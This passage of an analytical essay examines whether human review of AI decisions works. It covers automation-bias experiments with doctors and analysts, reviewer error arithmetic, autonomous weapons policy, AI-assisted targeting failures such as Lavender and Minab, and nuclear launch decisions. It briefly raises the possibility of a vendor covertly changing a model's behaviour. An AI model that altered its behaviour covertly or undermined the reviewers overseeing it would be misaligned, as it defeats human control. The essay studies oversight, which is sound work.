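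This account is stricter than a rule requiring a person in the loop, because a nurse who presses the button unthinkingly adds nothing to either tracking or tracing. But it is more permissive in that nobody has to decide the individual case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control does not always require a human decision shortly before each attack. A highly autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control, they think, if it were reliable enough, its users well trained and its missions suitably limited. An implanted defibrillator probably meets the tracking and tracing conditions already. A government could therefore have meaningful human control over a system and still break a rule that requires a person to make every life-and-death decision.

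Control in this sense doesn't make an action right either. If a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway to win a battle, the weapon tracks the commander's bad reasons and the killing traces back to the commander. The account also leaves open whose reasons should count when a designer, a commander and a legislator disagree. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept is still vague and contested among lawyers.

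### Do people improve on the machine?

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole system. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments that bear on whether a reviewer would notice a mistake.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), where g is Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis is close to a direct test of letting a human decide last.

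The average hides a large difference that depends on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and people 55%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

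This evidence is now fairly old, and the overall loss wasn't stable even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The team behind the 2024 analysis has since repeated it for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experimenters never measured how well the AI did by itself. The team also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, they found the same pattern as before in an almost entirely new set of studies.

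These averages don't show whether a person should make the final decision on irreversible matters. They weight every mistake within an experiment equally, but a reviewer who is slightly worse on average might still catch the rare mistake that kills someone. Looking at what people do when the machine is wrong helps assess that possibility.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to overlook what the machine missed. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

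*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how advice affects people's decisions in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew most. A little knowledge seems to make people more trusting than none. However, the experimenters randomly made the advice right or wrong, and the rates combine both cases, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

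*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study with the same task, looked at the mistakes made by 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

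The result is encouraging for training, but the cadets were much better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference in skill. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and no lives depended on the answers in either survey.

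The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably an overstatement. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so the figure would mean that people almost never accepted correct advice. The number of trials suggests that the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

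### Doctors and chatbots

Doctors are a harder test because they have real expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simulated AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists had independent information, because they could see the images, and the competence to interpret them, but most still followed the advice.

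Chatbots at first produced a different problem, which was that access to better advice barely helped doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% on written cases with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Presumably the doctors who had the chatbot discounted its advice or didn't know how to ask for it.

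Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included this training. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the unaltered advice was equally useful to both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one.

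Every doctor in that trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy below its level without help.

Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers concluded that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. That seems fair, but the chatbot wasn't giving them deliberate errors, so the trial doesn't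 show what they would have done with a bad recommendation.

Better AI may make the problem worse. If a system is right 999 times out of 1,000, careful checking almost never finds an error, and most people will gradually stop checking carefully. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

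### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

In the air-defence example, missed errors and wrongly overruled answers counted equally, but in many decisions one is worse than the other. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. A lenient reviewer who catches 20% of the errors and rejects 2% of the 900 sound recommendations leaves 80 errors and blocks 18 sound recommendations. A strict reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and rejects 10% of the sound recommendations leaves 30 errors and blocks 90 sound recommendations.

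Which reviewer is better depends on k, the number of wrongful refusals that would do as much harm as one error. Measured in wrongful refusals, the total harm is 100k with no reviewer, 80k + 18 with the lenient reviewer and 30k + 90 with the strict one.

| How bad is an error, compared with a wrongful refusal? | No reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad (k = 0.5) | 50 | 58 | 105 | No reviewer |
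| Equally bad (k = 1) | 100 | 98 | 120 | Lenient, barely |
| Twice as bad (k = 2) | 200 | 178 | 150 | Strict |
| Ten times as bad (k = 10) | 1,000 | 818 | 390 | Strict |

The strict reviewer is better when k exceeds 1.44 (72 extra refusals divided by 50 fewer errors). When k is below 0.9, it would be better to have no reviewer.

For many irreversible decisions, k is high. Deporting the wrong person is far worse than delaying a lawful deportation for a week to check the file. But if software allocates a donated liver and the reviewer blocks a correct match, the patient who should have received it may die. In that case k may be close to 1, and the strict reviewer may do more harm than the lenient one.

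Now suppose the developers improve the system until only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers stay the same. The lenient reviewer catches 2 errors and blocks about 20 good decisions, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than about ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The strict reviewer catches 7 and blocks 99, and is better than the lenient one only if an error is more than about sixteen times as bad. This is a reason to keep human review for grave and irreversible decisions as AI improves, and to drop it for routine ones. The calculation assumes that the reviewers go on catching the same share of errors, and Dell'Acqua's findings on recruiters give some reason to doubt that.

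The example also shows how a manager can choose the wrong reviewer. The lenient reviewer refuses 38 times and is justified in 20 of those cases (53%), while the strict reviewer refuses 160 times and is justified in 70 (44%). A manager who judges reviewers by the share of their refusals that are justified will prefer the lenient one, even where an error can kill someone. This measure in effect penalizes refusing, so staff will soon learn to refuse less.

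### What the human is there to do

Lawmakers have seldom asked for such figures. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials could use their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other information.

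Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The second flaw is that the policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If a law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, the agency can avoid the restrictions by adding someone to sign off on every decision.

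In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers see that algorithms are rigid or biased and that people are flexible, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. But a person and a machine working together can fail in ways that neither would alone, as happened with the radiologists.

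Crootof and colleagues think regulators should first say what the person is for, and they distinguish nine possible roles. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or answer for the result. The person may also slow the process down, help users deal with the system, stand in for human values, or keep a job in human hands.

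These roles call for different people and different working conditions. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act fast, while someone who is there to slow decisions down should take their time. A reviewer who corrects errors needs independent data and might work well without ever meeting the public. An official who protects the dignity of a family facing eviction probably has to listen to them, even if that doesn't make the decision more accurate. UNESCO's rule doesn't specify a role, and the arguments from error and dignity imply different ones, so two governments could both follow the rule and hire people for entirely different jobs. The meta-analyses are strong evidence about the corrective role but nearly irrelevant to the dignitary one.

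The role of answering for the result is the easiest to abuse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The operator shields the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a collision. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) relays a warning that both doctors and patients may become scapegoats for failures that began inside an opaque AI system.

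A rule of final human determination could encourage this, because it guarantees that a named person approved every fatal decision, and investigators naturally start with that person. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" when organisations make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell fair blame from unfair, since they treat causal power, knowledge and self-control as conditions for both effective oversight and moral responsibility. If the hospital gave the nurse only four seconds and a screen, the nurse couldn't have prevented the death and isn't to blame for it, but whoever set the time limit may be.

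### Designs for real review

Several arrangements might turn approval back into determination, though researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

One way to protect the reviewer's independent judgement, at least briefly, is to make them decide before seeing the AI's answer. This also leaves a record of their judgement, so an organisation can count how often people abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, and some participants still switched to the wrong answer. Nobody in either experiment saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how much the order helped. The arrangement is also labour-intensive, because the reviewer has to do the whole job unaided first.

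A second reviewer could help if the two are independent. Two lenient reviewers, either of whom can block an action, would together catch 36% of the errors instead of 20%, and would block about 36 good decisions instead of 18. But people who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things. If the second reviewer catches only what the first already caught, the organisation pays for two reviews and catches no more errors. Each reviewer may also be less careful because the other is there. None of the trials described above tested a second human reviewer.

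Researchers have tried using other AI systems as the second opinion. In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial's question, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors trained in AI who worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is useful, but the trial can't show which of the two cues produced it. The doctors were also relying on AI to tell them when to doubt AI, so an error that all the models missed would still get a green light.

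The evidence is mixed on whether explanations of the AI's reasoning help people. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, but in the 2026 update people gained more from an AI when it explained its reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. That is plausible, because a fluent explanation can make a mistake more convincing.

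Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether a reviewer would notice a mistake. The organisation inserts some recommendations that it knows are wrong, and stops them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them. With 50 planted errors, the lenient reviewer would catch about 10 and the strict one about 35, so a supervisor could tell them apart within weeks. A log of refusals alone can't show who notices mistakes, because someone who rejected 16% of recommendations at random would have the same refusal rate as the strict reviewer but would catch only 16 of the 100 errors. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations in *Human review* to log every override with the reasons, and suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional extra.

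Planted errors might also keep people alert. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study worked harder with an imperfect AI, and the radiologists made mistakes after an unbroken run of correct suggestions. But this evidence is indirect, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. They also take up time that the reviewer could spend on real cases.

Workload limits are the simplest measure, and the ICO asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. The doctors who used a chatbot in the 2024 trial spent an average of 519 seconds on each case. At that pace, one person could handle about 55 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks. An office that gives one person 500 files a day allows less than a minute for each, so any claim that the reviewer is deciding them isn't credible. Time alone isn't enough, though. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, and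 many still went along with the errors.

The most promising alternative may be to stop asking people to check everything. In the 2026 update, human-AI combinations did better when each side handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI gives a set of possible answers that has a known chance of including the right one. If the set contains one answer, it is accepted automatically. If it contains several, a person chooses among them, which on some tasks has been more accurate than letting the person choose freely. This directs human attention to the uncertain cases, but it also leaves the AI to settle some life-and-death decisions alone, and its single answer can be wrong. An organisation that wanted to follow UNESCO's rule could divide the work differently, for instance by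 having the AI measure and calculate while a person examines the patient or hears the family, and then decides.

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight is effective. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the case. Adding a reviewer wouldn't make up for missing evidence. Few of the designs above would meet this standard yet. The standard would also sometimes lead an agency to keep a purely human process that makes more mistakes than the algorithm would. Whether that is acceptable depends on the same ratio as the choice between reviewers, and on whether the people affected can undo the mistakes.

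## Killing in war and launching nuclear weapons

In war, the use of AI usually begins long before anyone decides to fire. By the time an officer approves a strike, software may have found the target, classified it and moved it to the top of a list. A rule that requires only the officer's approval still allows software to do all of that work.

### From finding a target to striking it

Armies divide up targeting in different ways, but most go through five steps: finding, identifying, listing, approving and striking. Suppose a drone films a lorry parked under some trees.

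| Step | What happens | What a person can decide | What AI may already have settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Software picks the lorry out of hours of video | Where to send the drone and what to search for | Which objects nobody will ever look at |
| Identifying | An analyst labels it a rocket launcher | Whether another source, such as a radio intercept, agrees | The label, and how certain it looks |
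| Listing | Staff rank it against other targets and choose a weapon | How urgent it is, and how much risk to civilians to accept | The ranking and the estimate of civilian deaths |
| Approving | An officer accepts or rejects the strike | Whether to go ahead, wait or ask for more | Most of what is on the officer's screen |
| Striking | A pilot or drone operator fires | Whether to call it off | The aim, and sometimes which lorry to hit |

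The officer who approves a strike often has the most authority but the least independent information of anyone involved. The analyst can ask for another picture of a target lorry, and the drone operator may see a child climb out of the cab. The officer between them mostly sees a map, a label and a number, which may all come from the same software.

Many of the buildings on the list can be mistakes even when the software is good. Suppose it checks 10,000 buildings, and the enemy is using 100 of them. It correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 buildings. More than half of the 189 buildings on the list are mistakes. An officer who catches a fifth of the mistakes still approves strikes on about 79 buildings that the enemy isn't using.

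The software can also do harm by leaving things out. If it misses a family sheltering next to the lorry, the estimate of civilian deaths will be too low, and the officer will have no reason to question it.

*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a new definition of autonomous weapons partly for this reason. Software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may be able to select and attack targets by itself, though people tend to picture an autonomous weapon as a drone. The definition would include any program that can do this without further action by an operator. CSIS wants the United States to adopt such software faster, under rules that cover the part of the system where the decision happens.

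For now, people still make the final call on most drone strikes in Ukraine. According to CSIS, a small attack drone typically needs three to six people, including a commander who decides on the attack. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, so both armies have a strong incentive to automate some of the crew's jobs. It is unclear how often drones already strike without a commander's decision. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, with Russia's V2U the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

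### Defences that fire by themselves

Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can fire without a human order, and hardly anyone campaigns against them. The obvious reason is that crews have little time to respond to an attack. A ship's radar might first detect a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 250 metres a second would arrive in 100 seconds, and one travelling at 700 metres a second in about 36. If twenty of the slower missiles arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each, and the interceptors need some of that time to reach them.

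The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon. It exempts weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are "time-critical" or too numerous to handle, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people.

An infantry squad under fire also has only seconds, but far fewer people would accept a machine shooting on its behalf. A missile flying at a ship is much easier to recognise than a hostile person. It has no civilian version, nobody is on board, and it can't surrender. The defensive weapon also stays with the ship or base, whose crew knows roughly what might fly past. Shooting at something harmless usually wastes an expensive interceptor, while failing to shoot can lead to hundreds of deaths. These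 differences make missile defence a good example of advance determination.

The limit to materiel targets protects people less than it appears to, because an aircraft presumably counts as materiel even with a pilot inside. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misclassified a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter as missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen.

The exemption is also wider than the usual justification for it, which is that people would die while a weapon waited for a human decision. It covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which have no crew to protect.

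### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires the military to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), who ran the aircraft identification experiment with Kahn, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many officials and commentators take the directive to mean that a person has to approve each attack.

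The directive does require approval of each type of weapon. Approval is needed before development and again before soldiers receive the weapon, each time from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator before continuing.

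That is better than an open-ended approval, because officials approve the weapon for particular uses and must review it again when those uses change. But it doesn't satisfy a rule that a person must decide each case, because an official in Washington who approves a type of drone doesn't know about the individual targets it will be used against.

There are several ways around the review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". A weapon also escapes the senior review if the military doesn't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons can run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A military can change its doctrine much faster than it can redesign a weapon.

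The directive also leaves out mines, cyber operations and anything that isn't a weapon system. Software that finds and ranks targets for people probably falls into the last group, so it can shape thousands of strikes without any of these officials having to approve the software.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews from then on. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the memorandum as calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A fully autonomous weapon that followed its commander's orders could meet that standard.

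NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress feared a quick rewrite would weaken the safeguards. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in a letter who was responsible for reducing harm to civilians from autonomous weapons and from software that only supports decisions (Gallego, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define the directive's phrase. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the military keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. In the draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These requirements describe a human on the loop. They would improve on an undefined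 phrase, but they depend heavily on testing, and the Pentagon had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the tests. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

Other proposals are stricter. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI asks Congress to set a minimum decision time before an autonomous weapon may kill. A minimum time would be easy to check from logs and would rule out approvals that take only seconds. Missile defences would need an exemption, and the extra time would achieve little if the officer had no other source to consult.

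While Congress debates the rules, the Pentagon is creating an organisation to use these weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a full Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set the timetable, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is meant to begin work by October 2027.

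### The Red Cross, other governments and Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed much tighter limits in 2021. It wants a treaty to ban all autonomous weapons aimed at people, and any others whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. Armies could use the remaining autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only away from civilians, for a limited time and over a limited area. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

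Of the main proposals, the Red Cross's is the closest to UNESCO's rule. But it would still allow an autonomous weapon to kill people in an attack formally aimed at an object, such as a tank with a crew inside. The Red Cross relies on the kind of target and the surroundings to keep the machine's task simple, much as the American exemption for missile defence does.

Britain's government said in 2022 that a weapon must not select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as the American one. It preferred applying existing law to writing a treaty, and Russia also considers existing law sufficient. China has supported a ban since 2018, but only on a tiny class of weapons. In a paper for the UN talks, it described an unacceptable weapon as lethal, outside human control from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in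 ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that people could switch off would not fit this description, so it would be allowed.

| | What it would forbid | Must a person approve each strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Unpredictable autonomous weapons, and any aimed at people | In effect yes for people, no for objects |
| United States | No type outright, but most need senior approval | No |
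| Britain | Weapons without "context-appropriate" human involvement | Depends on the context |
| China | Only weapons with all the features it listed | No |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | No |

These differences explain the modest result in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reported that the parties left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

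ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the same outcome as talks running aground. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had unsuccessfully proposed full treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of the year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted one could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

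The more hopeful reading is partly justified, because experts now have to produce a text after thirteen years of discussion. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and the states with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from a strict text. ABC News reports that, according to activists, some armies have already used drones that can strike independently, though not yet widely.

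### Three decisions that people made

All of these rules concern attacks a machine makes by itself. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses three recent cases in which a person was involved throughout and the process still went badly wrong.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza to pick out suspected members of armed groups. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of the time, and that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp". They said an officer could take about 20 seconds to approve a target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

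If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. The check was also unlikely to catch an error, because most people whom software might mistake for a fighter are men too.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the army's records. Both sides agree that people approved the targets, so a rule requiring only human approval would have made no difference. They disagree about what the approval involved, and a log of how long each approval took and what the officer looked at would help resolve this.

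On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a bomb hit an elementary school in Minab. Keating puts the deaths at more than 150, mostly children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children died, which could be consistent with Keating's total. The American military struck some 1,000 targets that day with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and supports targeting.

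A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that thinking about each strike, because many people work at once and planners choose many targets in advance, but the figure is often quoted as if it were the time available for each one. Fifty teams, for example, would each have had 72 minutes per target. The pace is a reason to worry about the quality of the checks, but it can't show how long anyone spent on the school.

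More time might not have helped. Keating thinks outdated data in the system was the likely cause, and an officer who checks a target against the same old data will find that it matches. Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that also blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If people did ignore warnings, somebody had the independent information that a real determination needs, but it either didn't reach the person who approved the strike or didn't persuade them.

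Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has since upgraded the system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, which seems sensible whoever was to blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it remains uncertain how much the software, the data or the people using them contributed to the mistake.

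Nobody died in the third case. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that during the war with Iran the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, believing that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the intelligence report was "entirely false". Keating writes that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One of CNN's sources thought the incident "almost started a war".

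CNN's report doesn't explain how the analyst used the AI or how the mistake was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the sources.

Unlike the mistake at Minab, this one was discovered in time. Boarding a ship takes longer than dropping a bomb, which may have given somebody more time to ask questions. The case also shows how many steps can separate the use of AI from the final decision. The commander who sent the planes may never have seen any AI output, only a report with a colleague's name on it. A rule about decisions "involving AI" would be hard to apply there, because the people deciding might not know that it applied to them. For such a rule to work,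 an intelligence report would at least have to record which of its claims came from an AI system and whether anyone had checked them against other sources.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude during the Iran war. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon had adopted a policy that its suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against it in February and March 2026, and blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk.

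The phrase "any lawful use" leaves decisions about autonomous weapons almost entirely to the Pentagon, because US law contains no general ban on them and American policy doesn't require a human in the loop. Anthropic was asking for a restriction that the government had not placed on itself.

The government has a serious argument too. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army can't plan around a supplier that may object in the middle of a war. CSIS similarly argues that the military must own its battlefield software, because a private company should no more control such an important capability than it should control the nuclear arsenal. Trump's June memorandum addressed the same worry. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes it as banning vendors from cutting off the military's AI.

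In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

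That reasoning applies to more than weapons. A company that can retrain a model to refuse some tasks could in theory also change the model's behaviour without telling the customer. A military has good reason to want protection against that, but it could protect itself by testing each version and controlling updates, without requiring the company to accept every lawful use.

Anthropic's condition about weapons would probably not have prevented the strike on Minab. It applied to the last step, where a weapon attacks without human oversight, but the outdated data seems to have entered much earlier. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). If a company can't find out whether its model helped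 choose a target, it also can't tell whether the human decision that followed was a real one.

### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Almost everyone accepts that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest case for UNESCO's rule because the deaths are certain, intended, and irreversible.

The usual argument for automation, that people react too slowly, is also weaker for nuclear launch than for missile defence. A ship can sink if it doesn't shoot in time, but a country with nuclear submarines at sea can lose its bases and still retaliate hours or days later. Its leader therefore gives up fairly little by waiting to see whether an alarm is real. A mistaken launch could kill millions, so a human reviewer is worth having even if they are very strict about approving one. This reasoning applies less to a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy on the ground,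 since its leaders may believe they have to launch at once or not at all.

Even a leader who wants to wait has little time to think before the first missiles land. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take ten or fifteen minutes. In that time, satellites must detect the launch, officers must assess it, and somebody must reach the president. That leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide, by common estimates.

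Petrov, who doubted a Soviet missile warning in 1983, is the standard example of why a human should be involved. He worked in early warning and kept a false report from being passed up the chain of command as a confirmed attack, but he wasn't deciding whether to launch anything. He had doubts because the warning showed so few missiles and because ground radar, which was independent of the satellites, showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

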